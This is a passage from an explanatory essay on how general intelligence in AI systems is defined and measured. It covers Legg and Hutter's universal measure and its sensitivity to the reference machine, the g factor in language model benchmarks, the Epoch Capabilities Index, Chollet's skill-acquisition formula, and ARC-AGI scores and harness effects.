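Legg and Hutter acknowledged that changing the machine can change the ranking. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, point out that a machine like Lisp, a programming language built around lists, would give more weight to environments that lists describe compactly. A machine like Prolog, in which programmers state logical rules, would favour environments with a logical structure. Someone trying to raise an agent's score would therefore work on different skills depending on the machine.

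### Leike and Hutter's theorems

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, examined how much harm a bad choice of reference machine can do. They used a slightly larger class of environments than the 2007 paper and discounted future rewards, which keeps every score between 0 and 1. A reference machine yields what they call a universal mixture, ξ (xi), a weighted combination of all the environments in the class, each with positive weight.

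In one of their examples, an agent that starts with action α in a certain environment gets a reward of 1 forever, and an agent that starts with action β gets 0 forever. Suppose a mixture gives this environment 99.9% of the weight and spreads the rest over all the others. An agent that starts with α then scores above 0.999, and an agent that starts with β scores below 0.001, however well it does elsewhere. Swapping the rewards for α and β reverses the result. So if two agents always start with different actions, one can choose a mixture that puts either of them near the top and the other near the bottom.

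In their main results about scores below, ε (epsilon) is any positive number, however small, and "AIXI for ξ" is an agent that acts optimally under the mixture ξ.

- For any AIXI for ξ and any ε, there is a mixture ξ′ under which that agent scores at most ε, while the highest possible score is at least 1 − ε.
- For any ξ and any ε, there is a mixture ξ′ such that AIXI for ξ′, when scored under ξ, comes within ε of the lowest possible score.
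- For any computable agent and any ε, there is a mixture ξ′ under which that agent comes within ε of the highest possible score.
- If rewards count only up to some fixed step m, there is a mixture under which every agent is optimal, so all agents have the same score.

An agent that never does anything is computable, so the third result implies that doing nothing is almost the most intelligent policy under some mixture.

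The second and third results rely on what Leike and Hutter call a dogmatic prior. They prove that for any computable agent π, any mixture ξ and any ε, there is a mixture ξ′ under which π's next action is the only optimal one after any history that is consistent with π's behaviour and leaves π's expected future reward under ξ above ε. To build ξ′, they give a large share of the weight to an environment that behaves just like ξ as long as the agent copies π, but gives no further reward once the agent departs from π. AIXI for ξ′ then has good reason to copy π, and while it does so it can't find out whether departing would really end its rewards, because the two environments look identical to it. In a game of predicting bits, such a prior can limit AIXI to guessing a third of them correctly, while tossing a coin would get half right.

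*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that exploration can help an agent with a bad prior. But exploration only changes how the agent behaves, so someone can still choose a mixture under which the exploring agent scores badly.

Leike and Hutter also prove that, in a class containing all of their environments, no agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in at least one. No ranking of agents in that class therefore holds under every weighting. For any two agents that act differently, the class contains an environment that gives the first agent full reward and the second none from the point where their actions first differ.

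### Four attempts at repair

To get a version of Υ that a computer could estimate, Legg and Veness generated random programs in BF, a minimal language with eight symbols, ran each as an environment and averaged the agent's rewards. Short programs come up more often, so they didn't need to calculate K. They discarded any program that needed more than 1,000 steps to respond. They ran each remaining program twice, once with its rewards reversed, so that acting at random would score zero on average.

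They tested five learning agents. With 100,000 turns in each environment, the agents finished in the expected order, and MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI, came first. With fewer turns, MC-AIXI fell in the ranking because it learns slowly, while the other four kept their order. The results were much the same after minor changes to the machine, such as using more symbols. This is encouraging, but BF was the only language they tried. Someone must still choose the machine, the time limit and the number of turns, and the number of turns affected the ranking.

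Hernández-Orallo and Dowe were more concerned that many simple environments, such as one that always gives the same reward, reveal nothing about an agent. They admit only environments in which the agent's actions can always affect its later rewards and in which acting at random earns zero on average. They replace K with a computable quantity, the length of the program plus the logarithm of its longest response time. Their "anytime" test adapts to the agent's level, and the examiner can stop it at any point, although a longer test gives a more precise score.

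This brings harder environments into the test but also narrows the task class. For example, some positions in draughts fail the condition because every move loses. The examiner must also decide how many environments to use and how many turns to allow in each. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe expect the choice of machine to matter less as those numbers grow, but still call it a "theoretical necessary choice". The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists the anytime test among the proposed tests of general intelligence, and adds that none has gained general acceptance.

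Whoever applies Goertzel's 2010 measure of capability supplies the probability distribution over goals and environments, so the measure does not need a reference machine. It is useful to someone who knows roughly what an agent will have to do, but it offers no mathematical way to choose the weights.

Samuel Alexander's *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) compares agents without adding up their scores. It treats each environment as a voter, whose vote goes to whichever agent earns more reward in it, or to a tie. *Representation and Invariance in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses the same method because Υ's infinite sum and uncomputable K make it hard to prove theorems about. Simply counting the votes doesn't work, because there are infinitely many voters. If agent A wins in every even-numbered environment and agent B in every odd-numbered one, neither has more votes.

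An ultrafilter is a rule that decides which sets of voters count as a majority. For any set of voters, either that set or everyone outside it is a majority, but not both. A majority remains one if more voters join it, and the voters common to two majorities also form a majority. This last condition prevents cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

The method still requires choosing an ultrafilter. Under some ultrafilters, a single environment decides the whole ranking. Mathematicians can prove that there are others without this property, but nobody can write one out in full. The even-numbered environments form a majority under some of these and the odd-numbered ones under others, so the ranking of A and B is as open as it was before. The method also counts an environment the same whether A earned slightly more reward there or vastly more.

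### Are some machines more natural than others?

The task class is always the set of all computable environments, and the reference machine determines only how much weight each one gets. But if a machine puts 99.9% of the weight on one environment, the effect is nearly the same as choosing a class that contains only that environment. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence that depends on the choice of machine.

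The best reply is that nobody would use the machines in Leike and Hutter's proofs. The machine that makes all agents equal up to step m has no program of m bits or fewer, and the dogmatic machine has one agent's behaviour built into it. Leike and Hutter call both unnatural. Legg and Hutter suggested using only simple machines, and expected that switching between these would make little difference for highly intelligent agents. The BF results give this some support, and agents' scores probably vary much less between sensible machines than between rigged ones.

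However, nobody has yet turned "natural" into a definition that picks out a machine. In 2010 Markus Müller tried by imagining universal machines that simulate one another at random, with shorter translators more likely, and looking for a stable long-run probability for each machine. He found that no such probabilities exist. Another proposal is to accept only machines with short translators to and from some standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard. This rule may also let in the dogmatic machine. With ε at 0.001, that machine needs at most 10 extra bits to run the standard machine's programs. The length of the translator in the other direction depends partly on the description of the favoured agent, which can be as short as "always do nothing".

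A natural machine could also be a poor guide to the tasks people care about. Legg and Veness expected a simple machine to emphasise small abstract problems, like the number series and logic puzzles in IQ tests. In their own test, many of the environments with programs around 30 symbols long seemed incomprehensible to them. They suggested that a more complex machine should resemble the real world, so that each challenge would come up about as often as it does in life. That frequency varies from person to person, so whoever built the machine would have to choose whose life to match.

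## A common factor behind many test scores

Psychologists use "general" for the g factor, or general factor, which they derive from correlations between many people's scores on different tests. This sense of the word involves no list of tasks and no weighting. Researchers have repeated the correlation analysis on language models and found a stronger factor than in people. The result describes how the models differ from one another, not how many tasks any of them can do.

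### Spearman's g and Thomson's alternative

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, even ones as different as classics and mathematics. He proposed that every test draws on one general ability, which he called g, and on a second ability specific to that test. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) gives the average correlation between cognitive tests in people as about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A general factor typically accounts for 40 to 50% of the variation in scores.

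Spearman later went further and argued that it hardly matters which tests one uses, provided that they are numerous and varied enough. He called this the "indifference of the indicator". Each specific ability affects only its own test, so over a large set the specific abilities average out and g remains. If he was right, researchers measuring g don't have to choose the task class carefully. There is some evidence for this in people. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, cites work in which separately designed sets of tests produced g factors that correlated above 0.95. But these sets all consisted of mental tests designed for people, which cover a much narrower range than all the tasks a varied set could include.

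In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that the same correlations could arise without any general ability. Suppose the mind has 100 small, independent abilities, and each test draws on a random 50 of them. Any two tests share about 25 abilities, half of those each uses, so their scores correlate at about 0.5, much as human scores do. With ten such tests, there is a 90% chance that no ability is used in all of them.

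Krakauer separates psychometric g, the statistical pattern in test scores, from psychological g, a single capacity that would explain it. Thomson could accept psychometric g and deny psychological g. A strong factor therefore doesn't show that a single ability produces it, though many people want "general intelligence" to mean such an ability.

### How to compute the factor

The usual method for AI benchmarks is principal component analysis. Suppose four models take three benchmarks and get these percentages:

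| Model | Reading | Maths | Coding | First component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 20 | 20 | 40 | −1.83 |
| Q | 40 | 60 | 20 | −0.77 |
| R | 60 | 40 | 60 | 0.29 |
| S | 80 | 80 | 80 | 2.32 |

1. Put the benchmarks on the same scale. Subtract each benchmark's mean (50 in all three columns) and divide by its standard deviation (about 22.4). Model P's reading score becomes −1.34. Each benchmark now has a variance of 1, so the total is 3.
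2. Calculate the correlation between each pair of benchmarks. Reading correlates at 0.8 with both maths and coding, which correlate at 0.4 with each other.
3. Find the weighted sum of the three standardised scores that varies most across the models, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. A computer can start from equal weights, multiply them by the table of correlations, rescale, and repeat until they settle. Here they settle at 0.64 for reading and 0.54 for each of the others.
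4. Apply those weights to each model, which gives the last column.
5. Divide the variance of that column, 2.35, by the total of 3. The first component accounts for 78% of the variance.

If every pair of K benchmarks has the same correlation r, the share is (1 + (K − 1)r)/K. With four uncorrelated benchmarks, it is still 25%. Factor analysis, which psychologists prefer, excludes the variation specific to each test and tends to give a somewhat lower share, so percentages from different studies are only roughly comparable.

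### The factor in language models

Ilić and Gignac analysed 591 language models on 12 tests of mathematics, reading, commonsense reasoning and specialist knowledge. All 66 correlations between tests were positive, with a mean of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance. They had expected four narrower factors beneath it, based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll list of human abilities, but found only one, which combined knowledge with reading.

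The factor may be stronger than in people because, as they point out, the tests were long and models don't get tired, so chance affected the scores less. The tests were also more alike than those in a full human battery, and none of them was spatial. Partly for that reason, they called the factor "artificial general ability" and avoided "intelligence". They also left open whether the models show mainly achievement, meaning acquired expertise, as Gignac had suggested in earlier work. Krakauer goes further and reads their study as favouring "achievement".

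Newer studies also find one strong factor but disagree about the remaining variance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks, and took this partly as a sign that current benchmarks measure much the same thing. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) scored only 14 models but used 950 metrics. The first component explained 80% of the variance. The rest was too large to be measurement error but was spread over many small components. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor explained almost 70% of the variance, but up to three factors were larger than random data would produce.

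Spearman's "indifference of the indicator" holds up fairly well on ordinary benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, such as maths and coding, and 0.79 within a category. The principle holds up much less well on safety tests. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed 134 models on eight safety benchmarks and found that a single factor fitted badly and accounted for only 47% of the variance. Some of these benchmarks reward a model for refusing harmful requests, while another penalises it for refusing harmless ones, so refusing more often raises a model's scores on some and lowers its score on the other. A defender of Spearman could fairly object that refusal reflects a model's disposition, whereas Spearman was writing about ability.

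### Krakauer's rise and fall

Krakauer asked whether the factor changes as models do. He collected scores for 39 models, released between February 2019 and December 2025, on 14 benchmarks. He reports that 42% of the possible scores were available, although his own count of 246 out of 546 comes to 45%. Only 19 models had scores on all five of his core benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition maths, programming and graduate-level science. For those models, the first component accounted for 90% of the variance.

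He then divided the models by release date and dropped the science benchmark:

| Period | Models | Mean correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer's explanation is that all the companies took the same approach in the second period, training larger models on more data. He says they then began to specialise, for example in models that reason at length before answering.

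The 64% in the last period comes from just four models, and he accepts that it cannot confirm a second factor. It could even arise if the benchmarks were unrelated. When he shuffled the scores of the seven models in the third period, which removes any real relation between the benchmarks, the first component still reached 64% in about one shuffle in twenty. With four models, this would happen by chance more often.

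The earlier fall, from 92% to 80%, has better support. With all five benchmarks and seven models in each period, the share fell from 92% to 77%. Krakauer argues that general improvement over time cannot explain this, because the models within each period came out only months apart. But the second period lasted 13 months and the third only six, so models in the second had more time to diverge in overall ability, which tends to raise correlations. Average scores also rose from 59% to 80%, leaving less room for models to differ near the maximum score. Specialisation may still be part of the explanation, but these figures don't separate its effect from the others.

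His evidence that models trade one ability for another is weaker. After he removed the first component, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were negative, and the mean of all ten was −0.24. The five benchmarks had nearly equal weights, so removing the component amounts to subtracting each model's average from its scores. A model that is above its average on one test then has to be below it on others. If the remaining scores vary equally across the five benchmarks, the mean correlation must be −0.25, whether or not any ability comes at the expense of another.

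### Why the scores rise together

Among children aged four to fourteen, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. Release date similarly contributes to the correlations between models' benchmark scores. In Krakauer's data, it accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variance in scores on each core benchmark. After he removed a straight-line trend over time, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, and every correlation stayed positive. Improvement over time therefore explains only part of the common factor.

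Model size is another possible explanation for the common factor. Kearns (2026) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that larger models do better at so many things that the extracted factor is often just a proxy for size. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between the factor and a model's number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. On a straight-line fit, size accounts for about 29% of the variance in factor scores, which is substantial but leaves most of it unexplained.

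Even after removing the effects of model age and size, training data could still make scores on different tests correlate. Models learn from overlapping collections of internet text. If one company adds a library containing both law and chemistry textbooks, its model may improve at both subjects even if nothing about law helps with chemistry. Companies also work to raise their models' scores on the benchmarks they know customers will look at.

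Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two worlds that would produce nearly the same scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs many apparently unrelated tasks, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, each ability requires separate work, and developers do all of it because customers want models that can do everything. Unlike the abilities Thomson described, these don't need to overlap between tests.

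Epoch AI ran a principal component analysis on its benchmark data to look for signs of either world. The first component accounted for about half the variance. The second, of borderline significance, gave positive weights to tasks such as operating a computer and negative weights to understanding video and to very hard maths. The five highest-scoring models on this second component were all versions of Claude. Anthropic, which makes Claude, had concentrated on agentic coding, in which a model programs over many steps. Epoch AI treats this as slight evidence for the contingent world, and thinks that developers' heavy spending on specialised training data may be stronger evidence.

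The correlations are real in both the deep world and the contingent world. But on an unusual task that no developer has worked on, a better model should still do better in the deep world and probably won't in the contingent one.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI also publishes a single number for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which according to Epoch AI's *Overview* combines 41 benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give the formula behind it:

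score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)).

C_m is the capability of model m, and D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b. The slope α_b controls how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability, and σ (sigma) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. If a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. A computer searches for the values of C_m, D_b and α_b that best fit the known scores. Two models can then be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link their benchmarks.

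With positive slopes, the formula predicts that a model with a higher C will score higher on every benchmark, so it cannot exactly fit a model that is better than another at code but worse with images. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number does not really capture a model's capabilities and say they chose it for simplicity. They also report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on a software benchmark, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on one that uses images. Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern.

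The index still depends on which benchmarks go into it. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its weight, just as splitting a task did in the office example. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* recalculates the index for maths or software alone, so a model that scores 155 overall might score 160 for maths. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic studies of AI capabilities, used the ECI to define the frontier and repeated its tests with other measures. One of its findings held up on a scale based on human preferences but not on a different index of benchmark scores.

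Epoch AI sets the ECI scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a value does not measure the share of tasks a model can do. Epoch AI says that only comparisons between models are meaningful, and that a highly specialised model may get a low value despite being very capable in its own field.

### A perfect factor and a task nobody can do

Suppose three models get the following scores on four tasks:

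| Model | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 30 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 50 | 50 | 40 | 0 |
| 3 | 80 | 70 | 70 | 0 |

Scores on tasks A, B and C rise linearly with one another, so each pair has a correlation of 1 and the first component accounts for 100% of the variance. Task D's scores don't vary, so step 1 of the calculation would divide by zero. Its correlations with the other tasks are therefore undefined, and an analyst has to leave it out.

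If the passing score is 60, model 3 can do three of the four tasks. If we add 96 tasks on which every model scores zero, model 3 can do only 3% of the enlarged set, but the factor is still perfect because the analyst has to leave those tasks out too. The analyst also has to leave out tasks that every model does flawlessly, so a common factor reflects only the tasks on which the models differ.

The first component's share also depends on which models are in the sample. If we add a fourth model that specialises in task A, with scores of 90, 30, 10 and 0, the correlation between A and each of the other two tasks falls from 1 to 0.33. The first component's share falls to 73%, even though the first three models are as capable as before.

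In real studies, researchers must choose which models to include in the sample. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 entries from a public repository. Many were near-copies, so they needed rules for which ones to count as distinct. Their results were similar in three samples of different sizes, but all three came from the same repository.

A claim about g therefore has to specify both a set of tests and a population of test-takers. It cannot describe one system's breadth, because a correlation between tests can't be calculated from a single system's scores. Ilić and Gignac take a similar view. They treat general intelligence as the tendency of scores to rise together, which appears at every level of ability, so even the weakest models in a population could have some of it. This is consistent with how psychologists talk about people, but it is far from what most people mean by AGI.

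Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, prefer not to assume a hidden ability behind the scores. They first define a model's generality as its expected score over a distribution of tasks, which can be estimated for one system alone. Because an average mixes breadth with level of performance, they also look at how success falls as tasks get harder.

### What a strong factor is good for

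Even if a common factor doesn't measure breadth, it can be useful for prediction. When results on many tests rise together, someone who knows a model's results on a few can estimate the others, whatever the reason for the pattern. Ho and colleagues report that their single number accounted for 81% of the variance, on average, on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. Those scores helped determine the number, so the 81% figure mainly shows that the formula fits them.

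They also ran a better test, which used the capability number to predict a model's time horizon. The time horizon is how long people need for the tasks that a model can complete at a given success rate. They fitted the relationship on about 60% of the models and checked it on the rest. The capability number explained 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks. This is evidence that combining benchmarks improves prediction, although the time-horizon tasks were mostly software work, which several of the benchmarks also cover.

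The strongest common factor is not always the best predictor. Kearns found that a model that separates size from capability predicted results on benchmarks left out of the analysis more accurately than one based on principal components. In *One Capability or Many?* (2026), the first component accounted for 79.4% of the variance among recent frontier models, but the structural and predictive tests gave conflicting results for economic benchmarks.

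The factor predicts scores best on tasks that resemble those already in the analysis. If a fifth model beat model 3 on tasks A and B, we could reasonably expect it to score high on C as well. The factor gives no estimate for D, because every model so far has scored zero on it. The new model might also score zero, or it might be the first to do the task.

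## Learning unfamiliar tasks as the mark of generality

Some researchers see generality as the ability to learn, so they think the tasks that no system has done yet matter most. On this view, even a very long list of mastered tasks cannot establish that a system is general, because it does not show how the system would handle a new task. Chollet gave the best-known version of this argument in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), along with a set of puzzles that grew into the ARC-AGI tests. By September 2026, an AI system had an almost perfect score on the latest of these tests, but the organisation that runs them still did not call the system AGI.

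### How developers can buy skill

People who play chess well had to learn how, so they could probably have learned many other things instead. Deep Blue's programmers worked out most of its chess for it, so its skill is better evidence of their intelligence than of its own. Chollet argues that developers can produce almost any level of skill at a task they know in advance, either by building in knowledge, as with Deep Blue, or by supplying data. He imagines a program that stores a vast number of situations from a video game, each with a good response. In a new situation, it copies the response from the most similar stored one. With enough examples, the program could play that game very well but would be no closer to playing a different one.

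He thought the AI systems of 2019 were not much better than this. OpenAI Five practised the video game Dota 2 for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat some of the best players in the world. Within days of its release to the public, much weaker players had found ways to beat it reliably. It also played a reduced version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100.

Chollet accepts that skill is the right thing to measure when a system is needed for only one task. A law firm that only needs contracts summarised has no reason to care how the system learned to do it, but it should care if it also expects the system to handle kinds of documents that nobody has anticipated.

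*On the Measure of Intelligence* does not claim to give the one true definition of intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in the form of a dialogue, grants that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that everything people mean by the word reduces to it. An elderly doctor may learn new things slowly and still treat more conditions than any of her students can. She has more breadth than they do, if breadth means the range of tasks she can do now, but less of the learning efficiency that Chollet wants to measure.

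### The formula

Chollet defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a scope of tasks. His formula for a system that has to reach a fixed level of skill, written partly in words, is:

Intelligence = average over the tasks in the scope of [ ω · θ · Σ P(C) · difficulty / (priors + experience) ].

- ω (omega) is the value that somebody places on success at the task, and θ is the bar.
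- C is a curriculum, meaning one particular course of training, and P(C) is its probability. The sum includes only the curricula that get the system to the bar, so a system that often fails to learn the task gets a lower score.
- Priors are the share of the solution that the system already has when training starts.
- Experience is the amount of relevant information, new to the system, that it receives in training, as a proportion of the length of the solution.
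- Difficulty is the share of the solution that one would still be missing if one had the untrained system and the simplest program that does perfectly in training. (Chollet's wording describes the share that these explain, but his formula gives the share that they don't.)

Chollet illustrates difficulty with points on a line. A learner sees that −0.75 is labelled "false" and 0.15 is labelled "true". The simplest rule that fits is that positive numbers are true, but it fails on the next point, −0.1, which is also true. A longer program that stores the examples and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right. Legg and Hutter wanted their measure to reward a preference for simple explanations, whereas Chollet's gives more weight to tasks where the simplest explanation of past examples isn't enough to handle new ones.

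Suppose three systems always learn the same task. Its shortest solution is 1,000 bits long, and ω · θ is 1. The quick learner starts with 200 bits of the solution and learns the other 800 in training. The forgetful learner starts with the same 200 bits but needs many things repeated, so it takes in 1,800 bits in training. The third system starts with 800 bits built in by its developers and learns the other 200.

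| System | Priors | Experience | Difficulty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Forgetful learner | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Mostly pre-programmed | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The pre-programmed system needed much less training than the quick learner, but its priors and experience add up to the same total, because both systems had to get the 1,000 bits from one or the other. The pre-programmed system scores lower because its task was easier. It had 80% of the solution from the start, so the difficulty could be at most 0.2.

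Chollet defines all three quantities through Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can calculate them exactly for a real system. He offers the formula mainly as a guide to what a good test should control.

### Where the task class comes back in

Chollet also ranks systems by how far they generalise. A program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possible game doesn't generalise at all, because it never faces a position it hasn't covered. Local generalisation means handling new cases of a known task, such as telling cats from dogs in photographs the system hasn't seen. Broad generalisation means handling a whole field of activity, including situations the system's creators could not foresee, as a robot would if it could make coffee in any kitchen. Extreme generalisation means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. In 2019, Chollet thought that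 only humans, and possibly some other animals, had reached this stage.

Chollet reserves the word "generality" for extreme generalisation over tasks that fall within human experience. He openly acknowledges that this task class is a choice, and he considers the value of one scope over another "entirely subjective". He also rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt to do without a human frame of reference. His formula contains most of the parts of a complete claim. The scope is the task class, ω is the weighting, θ is the bar, and priors and experience belong to the resource budget.

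The formula is less helpful for measuring breadth. Chollet defines a system's scope as the valuable tasks it can learn. If the score is an average over that scope, a system that can learn only chess may score as high as one that learns chess and a thousand other things equally efficiently. Fixing the set of tasks beforehand, and scoring zero for any task the system can't learn, would solve this. Chollet instead recommends comparing systems only on tasks that all of them can learn, but that comparison can't show which system is broader.

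The AI researcher Pei Wang defines intelligence without naming any tasks, as the capacity to adapt to one's environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. By this he means that the system has limited processing power and must respond in time to tasks that can arrive at any moment and have any content. His definition thus includes the resource limits that Legg and Hutter deliberately left out of theirs, and it excludes AIXI, which has unlimited computation. But a fairly simple program could meet all his conditions and still be able to learn very little. To show that one system adapts to more than another, someone still has to choose the environments to test them in.

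### What the ARC tests ask

The original ARC, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of 1,000 puzzles on coloured grids. In each, the test-taker sees about three examples of a grid before and after some change, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. In one puzzle, a diagonal line must bounce off a red obstacle. In another, the answer is whichever shape appears most often. Every cell of the answer has to be correct. The puzzles assume only Core Knowledge, psychologists' term for the grasp of objects, goals, small numbers and basic geometry that people seem to have from birth or soon after. To check whether people could solve the puzzles, Chollet tested them on three people with high IQs, and at least one of the three solved each puzzle.

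ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format as the original test but harder rules. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles take people about 300 seconds on average, compared with 30 for the originals. The foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests, tested the newer puzzles on more than 400 people who had no training.

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with 135 small games, of which 25 are public. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or even the aim. The score for each level is the human number of actions divided by the system's number, squared, so a system that takes twice as many actions as a person gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, a system that finished only the first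 three, with twice the human number of actions, would score 10%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking does not lower the score.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only the games that at least two of them finished. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that every game met this threshold, not that a typical person could finish them all. At launch, the baseline for the number of actions was set by the second-best of the ten players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The April revision of the *ARC-AGI-3* paper instead uses the upper median of the players who completed the level, which is an easier standard when most of the ten complete it.

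### One model, two scores

OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025, and the company's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% in July 2026. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster. The figures below come from the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Model | Date | Official score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
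| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% |

Astra also scored 99.9% on the same games. The difference comes from the harness. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes down and loses the rest of its reasoning after each move. The Provider Adapter harness preserves that reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so they fit. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) still gave the same two figures on 28 October.

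Neither more reasoning nor more money made up for the memory Astra lost in the Standard harness. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness, 34 points above its best Standard result. Every Standard run cost over $26,000, while every Provider Adapter run cost less than $24,000. A budget of $20,000 would have covered the run that scored 99.9% but not the one that scored 62.7%. A claim that Astra learns new games as well as people do therefore needs to specify the memory it was allowed, as well as the money or computing time.

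TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including one of TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two models had used different harnesses. OpenAI had already reported that Sol scored 38.3% when it kept its reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) calls this a tripling, but 38.3% is nearly five times 7.8%, so OpenAI was probably comparing it with another result.

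Which harness is fairer depends on the comparison. ARC Prize uses the Standard one to compare models from different companies, and thinks a future AGI should be able to cope with it. For a comparison with people, the other harness seems closer, since people remember what they were thinking from one key press to the next. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general-purpose settings that any customer can use, but not harnesses that contain knowledge of the test. Such knowledge can raise scores greatly. With a harness from researchers at Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but stayed at 0% on another.

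The number of actions is only one way to measure efficiency. In the Provider Adapter harness, at its highest reasoning effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. But the 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize had paid its human testers less than $18 per game. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes tighter limits in the official ARC-AGI-3 competition, where an entry gets one graphics processor for nine hours and no internet connection. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that the winning entry scored 24.03% under the limits of the 2025 competition, which used ARC-AGI-2.

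### From unfamiliar games to unfamiliar tasks

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that saturating the test would not prove that a system was AGI. It kept to this position in September, despite public claims to the contrary. It considers Astra a major advance, but notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. ARC Prize also defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and no finite number of successes could show that a system has this ability.

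A more modest claim is that a system that learns these games can probably learn most other things people can. Chollet hoped in 2019 that something like this would hold for his ARC puzzles, because people who do well on similar intelligence tests tend to do well at other mental work. He also called the idea highly speculative and listed "test validity is not established" among ARC's weaknesses. He relied on a correlation found among people, who have broadly similar brains and upbringings. It may not hold for machines that reach the same scores in a different way.

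A model can do well on one test of unfamiliar tasks and poorly on another. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol could solve nine in ten of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 but scored 7.8% on the games in ARC-AGI-3, although the same organisation had designed both tests with the same coloured grids and Core Knowledge. Some of the gap comes from ARC-AGI-3's harsher scoring and some from the harness, but even OpenAI's figure of 38.3% is far below what one would expect from the puzzle results alone.

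An unfamiliar test can also become familiar. Once developers know its format, they can generate millions of similar tasks and train on them, and *ARC-AGI-3* takes the view that this happened, deliberately or not, with the first two tests. Google's Gemini 3 used the right colour names for the numbers in ARC's grids, although the prompt had not mentioned ARC or the colours. Counting actions does not reveal such practice, because the count begins with the first move of the game. A system that had already played thousands of similar games would have high priors and face a low difficulty in Chollet's formula, but it would look like a fast learner on the leaderboard.

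Opus 5 may be an example. The Decoder notes that Anthropic developed it after the format of ARC-AGI-3 was public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, it improved on Opus 4.8 by much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It worked out a game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks the results are consistent with training on similar games, though his test cannot show whether Anthropic trained Opus 5 this way.

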